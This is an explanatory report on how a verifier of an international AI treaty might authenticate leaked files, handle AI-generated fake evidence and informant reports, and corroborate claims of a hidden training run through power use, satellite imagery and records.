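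The accused operator should have a chance to respond, but it doesn't need to see all the evidence. The verifier could ask for all purchase orders from the same quarter and compare their numbering and layout with those of the suspect order. If the operator claims forgery, the verifier can ask it to identify the error and supply the genuine version. A bare denial deserves little weight, but a genuine order with the same number and a different quantity could overturn the allegation.

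The verifier should then grade each document separately, as it does each claim in a report. It might judge the purchase order probably genuine and the training log unconfirmed. If the whole file received a single grade, a violator could point to one harmless mistake and demand that the verifier throw everything out.

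## Authenticating leaked files and emails

Jacques Baute's team exposed the Niger letters as forgeries mainly by checking their contents. A digital file may also carry evidence outside its text, such as the time someone last saved it, a camera's serial number or a mail server's cryptographic signature. Careless handling can destroy this evidence, so staff should preserve it before anyone reads the file.

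### From the first copy to outside records

As with the report itself, staff should preserve the original, take a hash and work only on a copy, ideally of the whole storage device. Opening a file can change its timestamps, so forensic examiners connect a device through hardware that blocks writing to it. They also recompute the hash before each later test to confirm that nobody has altered the copy since it arrived, though the hash can't show what happened before then.

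For the earlier period, staff need each file's provenance, including the machine it came from. They should also ask for the version closest to the source, because a log copied straight from a server may hold details missing from a photograph of the screen.

Metadata is the information that a file carries about its author, dates, software or device. Anyone with free tools can rewrite most of it, so metadata that fits the informant's story is weak evidence. Metadata that contradicts the story deserves more attention, though the mismatch may have an innocent cause. If a report supposedly finished in March has a creation date in June, someone may have forged it in June or just converted it to another format that month.

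Staff then compare the file with genuine documents from the same office, as the IAEA did with the Niger letters, and look for outside records that should match it if it is genuine. They should usually wait until last to ask the people it names whether they wrote or received it, because the questions can expose the informant.

### What a mail server's signature can prove

Emails can often be checked with a much stronger test. To stop spammers from forging senders' addresses, many mail servers sign outgoing messages using a system called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM). The server holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and its owner publishes a matching public key in the internet's address directory. For each message, the server computes a hash of the body, including any attachments, and combines it with headers such as the sender and date. It uses the private key to turn the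 result into a signature, which it adds to the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if someone has changed a figure in the text.

DKIM signatures can remain verifiable for years, although DKIM's designers did not intend this. The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green objects in *Ok Google* (2020) that this helps blackmailers prove that stolen mail is real. Google signed with a single key from 2012 to 2016, and because people archive public keys, a specialist could verify a 2015 email five years later. WikiLeaks, ProPublica and the Associated Press have used DKIM to help authenticate leaked emails.

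Staff need the raw message to check its signature, because a printout, screenshot or forwarded copy normally loses it. An informant who offers only printouts may not know this, but should be able to provide the raw messages when asked. Errata Security's *Yes we can validate leaked emails* (2020) demonstrates the process with a message saved in raw form from Apple's mail program and checked with an add-on for Thunderbird, another mail program.

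A valid signature shows that a server with the right key signed the message. It doesn't show who typed it, since an assistant, an administrator or a thief with the password could have sent it. It also doesn't show who received the message. According to Spam Resource's *DKIM replay attacks and what to do about them* (2022), someone can resend a signed message to a million people who weren't on the original list.

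The signature on one message cannot show whether other messages are missing. An informant could hand over a manager's validly signed order to start a banned training run and leave out the email that cancelled it an hour later.

The test also depends on the private key staying secret. In 2012 the researcher Zachary Harris found that Google and several other companies used keys so short that he could crack them within hours on rented computers, and he forged emails from Google's founders. Google then lengthened its keys, but a hacker can still steal a long one. Green wants mail providers to replace their keys regularly and publish the old private ones. Anyone could then forge an old message, so a signature on a leaked email would prove almost nothing. The software developer diziet (2023), in *DKIM*, released a tool that replaces keys and publishes the expired ones, and the owner of the domain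 rya.nc reports having published old keys for more than three years. In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green propose a replacement for DKIM that would stop thieves from proving that stolen emails are authentic.

On the day a signed email arrives, the verifier's staff should save the public key and register a hash of the message with a public timestamping service, which proves that the message existed by that date without revealing its contents. If the operator publishes its private key a month later, staff can still show that the signature was made before then. Looking up the public key might alert an operator that runs its own directory server, so staff should routinely collect the keys of every declared operator.

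A valid signature is also stronger evidence against the accused operator than for it, because the operator holds its own private key. An operator is unlikely to forge an email that incriminates it, but it could write an innocent explanation today, backdate it and sign it. Staff should give little weight to signed emails that an operator produces in its own defence, unless an outside recipient has held a copy since the date on the email.

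### The Hunter Biden laptop data

In 2021 the Washington Post obtained a portable drive that supposedly contained data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, President Joe Biden's son. The drive came from a conservative political researcher who had once worked for Stephen Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Some Republicans called the laptop evidence of corrupt business deals, while some Democrats suspected Russian disinformation. The newspaper asked Green and another security expert, Jake Williams, to examine the drive separately.

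The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that Green and Williams together verified nearly 22,000 of the almost 129,000 emails, or about 17%, by their signatures. Only some emails carry signatures, and the two had little else to rely on because people had damaged key files while handling the drive. The experts found no clear evidence of tampering, but Williams noted that several pieces of evidence that could have revealed it were unavailable. The emails they could not verify may still be authentic.

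The newspaper also looked for outside confirmation of the emails it reported on. Swedish government records confirmed messages about an office that Biden rented, and bank documents from Senate investigators confirmed the substance of others. Reporters also checked some emails with other recipients. The bank documents provided evidence that signatures could not, because a genuine email may contain a false statement about a payment.

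A copy with better provenance allowed a firmer conclusion. CBS News' *Copy of what's believed to be Hunter Biden's laptop data turned over* describes a review of data from the lawyer for the Delaware repair shop where Biden reportedly left the laptop in April 2019. The lawyer said it was an exact copy of what the shop had given the FBI. Two forensic investigators found no sign of tampering and no new files from after that April, whereas some versions in wider circulation reportedly contained later additions. The drop-off date was a useful test because any newer file would have needed an explanation. But the review relied on the lawyer's word that the copy was exact. If the FBI had published a hash of its copy, anyone with the lawyer's version could have checked whether the two matched.

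The Washington Examiner's *Hunter Biden's laptop is 100% authentic, forensic examination concludes* reports a stronger conclusion from the examiner, Dimitrelos, who pointed out that DKIM is only one part of authenticating an email and relied on hundreds of identifiers and thousands of photographs that tied the laptop to Biden. These are good evidence that the laptop was his, but they could not show that nobody had added or altered a document, so "100%" goes too far.

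People may agree on the wording of an email but disagree about its meaning. Two of Hunter Biden's former business partners told CBS News that a line in a 2017 email about a share held for "the big guy" referred to his father. The man who wrote the email told the Wall Street Journal that Joe Biden was not involved.

### The CBS memos

In September 2004 the CBS programme *60 Minutes Wednesday* presented memos that suggested lapses in President George W. Bush's service in the National Guard, a reserve force, in the early 1970s. CBS had only copies, so no examiner could test the paper or ink. Critics soon pointed out that the typeface and spacing looked like those of a modern word processor. The source, a retired Guard officer named Bill Burkett, then admitted that he had misled the network about where he got the memos. CBS News conceded that it could not authenticate them, and the programme's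 reporter, Dan Rather, apologised.

CBS appointed a former US attorney general and a retired head of the Associated Press to investigate. They concluded that the network had failed to follow basic journalistic standards, partly because colleagues deferred too much to a respected producer and to Rather (PBS, 2005). CBS had told viewers that an expert had authenticated the memos, but he had authenticated only one signature on one of them. A signature on a copy is especially weak evidence, because a forger can paste a genuine one onto a new page, as an IAEA official believed someone had done with the Niger letters.

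CBS had also never found the man who Burkett first said had given him the memos. One conversation with him might have stopped the broadcast. The president of CBS News had urged caution before the programme aired, but he was still pressing staff for better evidence afterwards. The investigators did not determine whether the memos were forgeries, and they did not need to, because CBS had no sound basis for calling them genuine.

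### The Xinjiang Police Files

Researchers can sometimes authenticate a large leak without signatures. A hacker gave the German researcher Adrian Zenz tens of thousands of files from police computers in two counties of Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. The hacker wished to remain anonymous and set no conditions. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) explains how he tested whether the files agreed with each other and with outside evidence.

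The files included more than 5,000 photographs of people police had brought in. Zenz compared the identity numbers linked to the photographs with those in other files. Where the photographs still had metadata, he used dates and camera serial numbers to work out which came from the same camera. In a 2018 speech, the regional party secretary, Chen Quanguo, described remarks by the national police minister. The cache also contained the minister's own speech, which matched Chen's description. This match is reassuring, though a forger could have written both speeches.

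The outside checks are stronger because a forger could not control them:

- A state report confirmed the timing and title of Chen's speech.
- A county government website confirmed the birth date, degree and job of a senior police officer.
- Satellite images and construction tenders matched the locations of the camps.
- The files listed about 286,000 people in one county, close to the 284,000 in official statistics for 2018.

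Zenz acknowledges that someone who wanted to discredit research on Xinjiang could have built false files around public facts like these. He replies that only the Chinese government could plausibly have produced so much material, including photographs taken inside police stations and camps. This argument is persuasive against a lone fabricator but less so against an intelligence service, which could steal genuine files and change a few lines. Chen's speeches, which contain some of the most damaging statements, are plain Word documents without official formatting, and the photographs do little to show that the speeches are unedited. Police directives that repeat Chen's instructions and former detainees' accounts of similar treatment support the speeches better.

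Zenz works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which strongly opposes the Chinese government, so independent checks were valuable. He shared the files with 14 news organisations, according to ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists, and media teams checked the locations themselves. DW reported that China's foreign ministry dismissed the files as "cobbled-together material".

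### Altered pages among genuine ones

A forger who has stolen real files can hide a false page among them. David Satter, an American journalist banned from Russia, typed his password into a fake Google page on 7 October 2016. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut, a self-described group of pro-Russian hacktivists, published documents from his account. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) describes how researchers at the University of Toronto obtained Satter's originals and compared them with the published versions.

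Several documents showed no sign of alteration. One did not match its original, a report by Satter on an investigative project at the US government-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty. The original listed 14 articles from the project. Someone had added ten more by other outlets, deleted references to Radio Liberty and changed the dates to fit. The altered report made it look as if Satter was paying Russian journalists and anti-corruption activists, including the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, to attack the Russian government. Almost all the added articles were real, so a reader who looked them up would have found them. CyberBerkut posted the report as screenshots, which left no metadata to examine. Russian state media then quoted people who called it evidence of a CIA plot.

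A year earlier, CyberBerkut had published files from the Open Society Foundations, an American grant-maker, that had been altered to make it appear that the organisation was funding Navalny's anti-corruption foundation. The forger had made small mistakes, such as putting a dollar amount in a budget's column for approval dates, but a real clerk could make the same mistake. The alterations became clear when another website, DC Leaks, released the same files without them. The organisation's IT staff later supplied the originals, which confirmed the alterations.

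One authentic page is therefore weak evidence that the next is authentic. Suppose an intelligence service steals 40 genuine emails and alters one. If staff check ten at random, there is a 75% chance that they miss the altered one and all ten pass. Staff should start with the pages the allegation depends on, and also check which emails lack signatures. If 39 have valid signatures and the only email that mentions illegal training has none, someone may have altered it and removed the signature. But it may also be an internal email, which some companies' mail systems don't sign.

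The best test is to compare leaked files with the originals, but this requires the cooperation of someone who has them. Citizen Lab points out that victims of a theft may be unable, unwilling or forbidden to release the originals. In a treaty case, the accused operator might also be a victim of theft, and it could refuse either because it is guilty or because it wants to protect trade secrets. An operator could also claim that it planted false files itself to confuse hackers. Emmanuel Macron's staff claimed to have done this after files from his 2017 French presidential campaign leaked. Treaty staff could ask such an operator for records showing when it created the decoys.

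### Files from inside an AI developer

A verifier would have to adapt these methods to files about a secret training run. Suppose the Hall 4 technician's friend adds job-scheduler records and a chat export to the purchase order, training log and 40 emails. Only some of these files would normally carry a signature or leave a copy outside the company.

| File | Signature | Who else may hold a copy |
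|---|---|---|
| Email | Often DKIM if it left the company | Outside recipients |
| Chip purchase order | Seldom on the order itself, but DKIM covers it if the operator emailed it | Supplier, with matching records at freight companies, banks and customs |
| Job-scheduler record | Normally none | Normally nobody, unless the operator rents its computers |
| Training log | Normally none | Normally nobody, unless an outside service stores it |
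| Chat export | Normally none | The chat provider and the other participants |

The purchase order is the easiest to test. If the operator emailed it to a supplier, the supplier's copy of the message should carry the operator's signature, which also covers the attached order. Delivery and payment records can show whether the sale went ahead. But all these companies may be in the accused country, whose government could pressure them to delete or change their records. As with the operator, staff could ask a supplier for a whole quarter's orders to avoid singling out Hall 4.

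The records of a job scheduler, the program that assigns chips to tasks, typically list each job's number, owner, machines, start time and end time. An administrator can edit them, but careless changes leave contradictions, such as two jobs that had sole use of the same machines at the same time. Staff can also check that the listed owner worked there on that date, and compare the job's dates with the electricity supplier's records.

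Staff can check the arithmetic in a training log, which tracks a model's progress during training. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (adjustable value) for each token (piece of text) it processes. Suppose the friend's log shows a model with 100 billion parameters processing 10 trillion tokens in Hall 4 in two days. That would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, 9,000 of them could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in two days, so the log must be wrong. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the run would take about 19 days.

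A competent engineer would get these sums right, and a forger who started from a genuine log of a permitted run would have realistic numbers. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that a log is genuine, though failing it is strong evidence against it.

Chat exports are usually plain text that anyone can edit. The company that hosts the chat may have its own copy, but the verifier would probably need help from the government of the country where the company is based to get it. Staff could also ask another participant to show the same conversation on their own phone, if that person can be approached safely. Even with some secure messaging apps, one person can fabricate a conversation with another that passes the cryptographic checks, as rya.nc explains.

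A verifier could make unsigned records easier to test by requiring operators to submit a hash of each day's scheduler records and training logs. The hashes would not reveal the contents. If an informant later brought an exact copy of one day's file and its hash matched, staff would know that it was the version the operator had recorded at the time. A mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the informant's file could be a forgery or the operator could have been submitting hashes of false records from the start. Staff would then have to go back to the electricity and delivery records.

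## Evidence fabricated with generative AI

One of the forged Niger letters had the wrong foreign minister's name on it. A forger today could ask a language model to check for such mistakes. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, can also write long technical reports, make staff badges, imitate voices and suggest answers during a live interview. Someone who has never worked in a data centre can therefore supply much of what an insider could.

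Before generative AI, a competent technical report was some evidence that its source was genuine, because such reports were hard to forge. Suppose that four in five genuine insiders could produce one, but only one in twenty fabricators could. An insider was then 16 times as likely as a fabricator to produce such a report. If AI raises the fabricators' share to three in five, an insider is only 1.3 times as likely to produce one, and the report gives the verifier almost no evidence that the source is genuine.

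Generative AI probably helps lone fabricators more than intelligence services, which could always afford good forgers. Mulligan notes that in the past, fabricators with convincing photographs or documents had usually had help from an intelligence agency. Good forgeries are therefore no longer a sign that a state is involved. He also warns that a fabricator can give a language model the names of colleagues, an organisation's structure and his own past reports, and get new stories that fit them. This makes consistency across an informant's reports weaker evidence of honesty.

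### The food-delivery hoax

In early January 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer at a food-delivery company accused the company of cheating customers and drivers. He alleged that it gave drivers a "desperation score" and hid well-paid orders from those who seemed likely to accept bad ones. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the post got 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X got more than 36 million views. Casey Newton, the journalist who founded Platformer, wrote to the poster and received a reply on the messaging app Signal nine minutes later.

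Newton asked for proof of identity, and the poster sent a picture of an Uber Eats staff badge. The next morning the poster sent an 18-page report full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" on every page, which appeared to come from a research group at Uber. Newton admits it fooled him at first. He didn't know enough about the subject to see that it was nonsense, and he badly wanted the story.

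Several things then made Newton suspicious. The report backed up every allegation in the post, including some that did not belong in a technical paper, such as a plan for evading regulators. It also proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying or arguments. The poster mentioned that other reporters had the document, asked when Newton would publish, and could not suggest a colleague who might explain it. His messages had spelling mistakes, while the original post had none.

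Newton uploaded the picture of the badge to Gemini, Google's AI model, which can detect SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's image tools add. Gemini reported that Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. Newton then asked for the poster's name and LinkedIn profile. The poster said goodbye and deleted his Signal account a few hours later.

The mark exposed the badge only because the poster had used a Google tool. Newton's other checks did not depend on which tool was used. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company read the report and pointed out that companies write up experiments in narrow documents and don't put sinister plans in writing. Asking for a name and a colleague also worked, although a genuine but frightened informant might have refused both. A verifier has an advantage over Newton because it could offer to confirm a name through a lawyer.

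The hoax did some harm even though Newton caught it. The post named no company, but both Uber Eats and DoorDash publicly denied that it described them. In Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax* (2026), a DoorDash executive said the company wanted anyone reading the discussion to know the post was not about it. Nobody has established the poster's motive. Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes about digital deception, assumed it was a prank, but told Newton that the hours he spent on it took time away from real leads.

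### Floods of machine-written reports

One hoax can take up a journalist's weekend, but hundreds can shut down a reporting channel. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Its maintainers accept reports of security flaws from anyone, and until early 2026 they paid for valid ones. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). In January 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours. By then the project had received 20 that year, and ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026) reports that none of them described a real vulnerability.

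Stenberg had already tried to keep such reports out. According to LWN, a Linux news site, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, who could open new accounts, and shamed others in public, which helped a little. He then stopped the payments and closed the channel for a month.

When it reopened without rewards, it received even more reports, but they were much better. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, at or above its level before AI. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). On one Thursday that month it received 18, which the newsletter *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026) compares to two months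 of reports two years earlier.

It is unclear why the quality improved, because AI models got better at finding flaws around the time that curl stopped paying. Programmes that still pay have had a worse year. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs such schemes for other companies, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports that in October Google suspended part of its paid programme for open-source software until the end of the year because most of the automated submissions were invalid. This fits the earlier advice to pay an informant only after confirming the allegation.

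The remedies that software projects chose would work poorly for a treaty verifier. The curl team accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the break went well, though he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. A verifier that closed for a month could miss an entire training run. In late October, curl began sending minor reports to a public page where outsiders can help assess them (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*), but a verifier can't publish what a frightened engineer has told it.

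Capping the number of reports can also keep out true ones. Apple capped submissions and made researchers wait 30 days between batches. An Italian start-up, Bynario, then found a flaw that could give an attacker full control of a Mac, but could not report it because of the cap, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple later contacted the company. A cap on each sender would do little against a state that can create thousands of senders.

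The length of each report can be as much of a burden as the number. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes surges in the number of requests from surges in their complexity, and points out that rate limits are unlikely to help with complexity. British councils have both problems. According to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), the head of a council lawyers' association told the Guardian that complaints that once ran to two pages are now mostly around ten times as long, and that one reached 200 pages. If treaty staff needed four hours to split up and grade a report, a day like curl's in May would take 72 hours of work, or a full day for nine people.

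Curl's experience suggests a better filter. Stenberg finds that good reports open with a short summary by a human and often include a working demonstration of the flaw, so a maintainer can test the claim without trusting the sender. An allegation about a data centre rarely comes with such conclusive evidence, but the intake form could ask for a few sentences and one fact that staff can check against records they already hold, such as the number on an inspector's seal. Staff could read the reports that include these first and keep the rest. A genuine informant may not have such a fact, so its absence should only delay a report.

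### Software that detects AI text, images and voices

A verifier who screens reports with software that detects AI-written text may get conflicting results. The Verge ran the 586-word food-delivery post through eight detectors and chatbots, according to a repost in techyes' *Viral reddit delivery app ai scam* (2026). Five rated the post as probably AI-written, two rated it as human-written, and ChatGPT gave no definite answer.

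Older studies found that detectors made serious errors, both flagging human writing as AI-written and missing AI text. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-written, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues used a second program to reword AI text. The detector DetectGPT caught 70% of the text before the rewording and 5% afterwards.

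The best detectors have since improved. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors of either kind, even on text that other software had reworded to seem human. Pangram was also among the tools that flagged the food-delivery post. But these results may not hold for the next generation of language models, and few tests cover technical reports translated from Mandarin.

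Detectors of AI-made images and audio do much worse on real cases than in the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on real and AI-made recordings and pictures that had circulated in 2024. The detectors' scores on the accuracy index that the National Research Council used for polygraphs were 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. A detector that had scored 0.95 on images would therefore score about 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

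Ordinary listeners can't reliably detect cloned voices. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-made only about 60% of the time. A verifier's handler who knows an informant's voice should therefore not treat a phone call as proof of who is speaking, and the code word agreed at the first contact is a safer check.

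### Watermarks and signed photographs

Some companies mark what their tools produce so that it can be identified later. Google's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but Google's software can detect. For text, it slightly shifts the model's choices between similar words, which leaves a statistical pattern over a long passage. Google designed the image mark to survive cropping and compression, but acknowledges that the text mark is much harder to detect after thorough rewriting or translation.

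Other companies try to show that a picture is genuine. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard under which a camera signs each photograph much as a mail server signs an email. The signature also covers details such as the time and the camera model. Editing software that follows the standard adds a signed record of each change, so anyone can check whether the image has been altered since it was last signed.

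A valid signature shows that a particular kind of device or program processed the file. It can't show that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. Signing keys and cameras can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that came from another source.

A file without a mark may be genuine or fake. Most cameras and phones in use don't sign photographs, and many messaging apps strip the signature when they send a picture. An informant may also remove it on purpose, since details about the camera could help an employer find its owner. A fake may lack a watermark because the forger used a tool that doesn't add one, or damaged the mark afterwards. If Gemini had found no watermark in the Uber Eats badge, Newton would have learned only that Google's tools had probably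 not made it.

Finding a mark does not prove that a picture is fake. Google's result for the badge covered pictures that its AI had edited as well as those it had generated. If the Hall 4 technician photographed her real badge and used an AI photo tool to remove her name, her picture might carry the same mark as a complete fake. Staff should ask her for the unedited version or have her lawyer look at the badge.

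### Honest informants who use AI

An honest informant might have a language model write her report because she doesn't speak any of the verifier's languages, wants to disguise her style in case her employer compares the report with her emails, or finds it hard to describe what she saw. Foxwell (2026), in *Understanding Risks Of Employees' AI-Drafted Complaints*, writes that workplace investigators already see a growing number of complaints and ethics-hotline reports that AI appears to have drafted at least in part.

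Even an accurate AI detector can therefore be a poor guide to whether a report is true. Suppose that half of 100 reports are true, and that informants used AI to write 30 of the true reports and 40 of the false ones. A detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 10% of human text would flag 29 true reports and 37 false ones. A flag would lower the chance that a report is true only from 50% to 44%, and a verifier that discarded every flagged report would lose more than half of the true ones.

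The curl reports are a real example. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in October 2026 that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent, and that they were typically correct, though much too long. A year earlier, most had been worthless. The maintainers could not have used signs of AI use to tell the correct reports from the worthless ones. Britain's information regulator similarly tells public bodies that a freedom-of-information request drafted by AI still counts, according to Media Drum World.

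AI can still put false claims into an honest report. An employment specialist told the Guardian that chatbots inflate small incidents into serious offences, and the head of the council lawyers' association said chatbots sometimes invent material. The technician might type that she saw racks she didn't recognise and get back a paragraph about a secret training cluster. Staff should ask for her original notes, in her own language, and have her retell the story without the text in front of her. If she no longer mentions the secret cluster, they should drop that claim and keep the others.

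Using AI can also expose the insider, because her employer may keep a copy of any report she pastes into a chatbot it runs. The verifier could prevent this by accepting reports in any language, providing its own translators, and rewriting any passage before showing it to the accused party.

### When an accused state calls true evidence fake

Generative AI also makes it easier for a violator to deny real evidence. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, a benefit that lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend." Accused governments were already making similar claims. Iran objected that electronic documents could have been manipulated, and China called the Xinjiang files cobbled together.

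Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*. They showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. When the politicians falsely called the reports misinformation, they won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but largely failed to among people who had seen it on video. The surveys predate the wide availability of realistic AI video, so a video might persuade fewer people now. The results may also not apply to treaty staff, who would have more time and better evidence than the voters surveyed.

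In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, claimed that two leaked recordings of him criticising his own party were fabrications. The news organisation Rest of World had specialists test them for *An Indian Politician Says Scandalous Audio Clips Are AI Deepfakes*. The specialists could not rule out tampering in the first, noisier clip, but judged the second to be authentic. A treaty verifier could expect similarly mixed results, since tests on poor copies will often be inconclusive. An accused state can always point to the most doubtful item.

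A state could go further and plant fake evidence itself. An operator that learns someone has photographed Hall 4 could publish a few obviously AI-made pictures of the hall under a false name, expose them, and claim that all the pictures are fake. If staff have already graded and timestamped the genuine pictures, fakes that appear a week later have no bearing on them.

When an operator says that evidence against it is AI-made, the verifier should treat this like any other claim of forgery and ask the operator for the true record. For a photograph of a hall, the operator can respond most directly by letting someone look at the hall, and an operator that refuses should have to explain why.

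### What is still expensive to fake

A language model can write a convincing delivery note in seconds, but it can't put a matching entry in the freight company's database. Matching outside records have therefore kept their value as evidence, while a well-written report is now much weaker evidence than it used to be. Staff need to get the records from the company itself, because a picture of its database on the informant's phone is as easy to fake as a badge.

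Physical traces, such as the power that thousands of chips draw, are even harder to fake. Someone who forges a photograph of a hall full of racks still can't produce the hall. Likewise, an operator that claims the photograph is fake still has to explain why it has a hall that looks the same.

Repeated in-person meetings are also much harder to fake than messages. One person with a language model could run 50 online informants, each with a consistent history, but could not attend meetings as 50 different people with 50 passports. A fabricator who has no phone at the meeting also can't get help with an unexpected question, such as one about the night shift. Mulligan argues that as AI spreads false information, the ability to build up and test a source's reliability over time becomes more important.

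An intelligence service can overcome these obstacles, especially in its own country. It can order a carrier to add an entry, fill a hall with empty racks, and send a real employee to every meeting. Generative AI therefore makes in-person checks much more useful against fabricators than against planted reports. Meetings also endanger honest informants, and some can't travel or slip away from work. The verifier should keep accepting reports from people it can never meet, and focus on records and physical traces that don't require the informant to appear.

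## Corroborating a claimed AI violation and weighing the evidence

Corroboration is evidence that supports a claim and does not depend on the person who made it. Suppose that in late April a man who services industrial chillers contacts the verifier, and staff confirm his name and job. He alleges that a company has put chips equivalent to 20,000 Nvidia H100s in a building registered as a frozen-food warehouse. He saw the racks on two visits. A site engineer told him that the chips had been training a model since 1 April and would need ten weeks. The company has not declared the building as a data centre.

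### What should be visible if he is right

Staff can also calculate how much computation the allegation implies. At 40% of full speed, 20,000 chips would perform about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 5 × 10²⁵ in ten weeks. That is about 50 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), so 20,000 would draw about 26 MW. Cooling and other overheads would raise the total to between 31 and 36 MW, based on the ratios in *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to how it estimates the size of AI data centres. Epoch AI's cost model implies that the site cost about $1 billion, including nearly $700 million for servers and networking.

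| Sign | What the allegation predicts | Innocent explanation | Reliability of the check today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and heat | Steady load of 31–36 MW since 1 April | Bitcoin mine, or a data centre without AI chips | Good at this size if nobody hides the site, poor below 10 MW |
| Construction | Substation, chillers and generators in place by April | Factory or cold store expanding | Good for large new sites, weaker for converted buildings |
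| Chip purchases | About 2,500 eight-chip servers | A reseller's stock awaiting delivery | Partial, because many chips have no known owner |
| Staff movements | Technicians on site day and night, AI engineers moving nearby | Ordinary shift work, or a secret commercial project | No published error rates |
| Declared logs | Chips or preparatory experiments missing from the company's other sites | Breakdowns, scrapped chips, a failed logger | Weak, because operators can edit their own logs |

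### Power and heat

Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container.

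The 10 MW figure comes from one test of an image classifier, which found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study cannot establish the smallest detectable site. They also think a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the alleged warehouse. More efficient chips will make hiding easier. If performance per watt keeps improving by 1.6 times a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart report, then in three years the same run would need only about 6 MW of chips and servers.

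A hot building that uses a lot of electricity may have nothing to do with AI. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, published one of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, showing its cooling systems and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mining sites, some drawing up to 500 MW. Like AI data centres, mines use power at a steady rate day and night. So do cold stores, though even a large one would rarely need more than a few megawatts. Power use well above that would therefore count against the explanation that a site is a cold store, but not against the explanation that it is a bitcoin mine hiding from the tax authorities.

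Heat images are most useful for showing whether a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW data-centre building in Vineland that had reportedly started up in October 2025. The cooling units were in place, but the roof was uniformly cold, so the building was not yet operating. SynMax sells these surveys, so it has an interest in promoting them, but the method is simple enough for another firm to repeat.

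A thermal image can also miss a short run. The verifier would have ten weeks to capture a ten-week run, but the same chips could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. A cold roof a week later would not show whether that run had taken place.

Outsiders can also estimate a site's size without entering it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, company disclosures and chip data. Such estimates can be badly wrong. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips yet have no obvious cooling fans outside.

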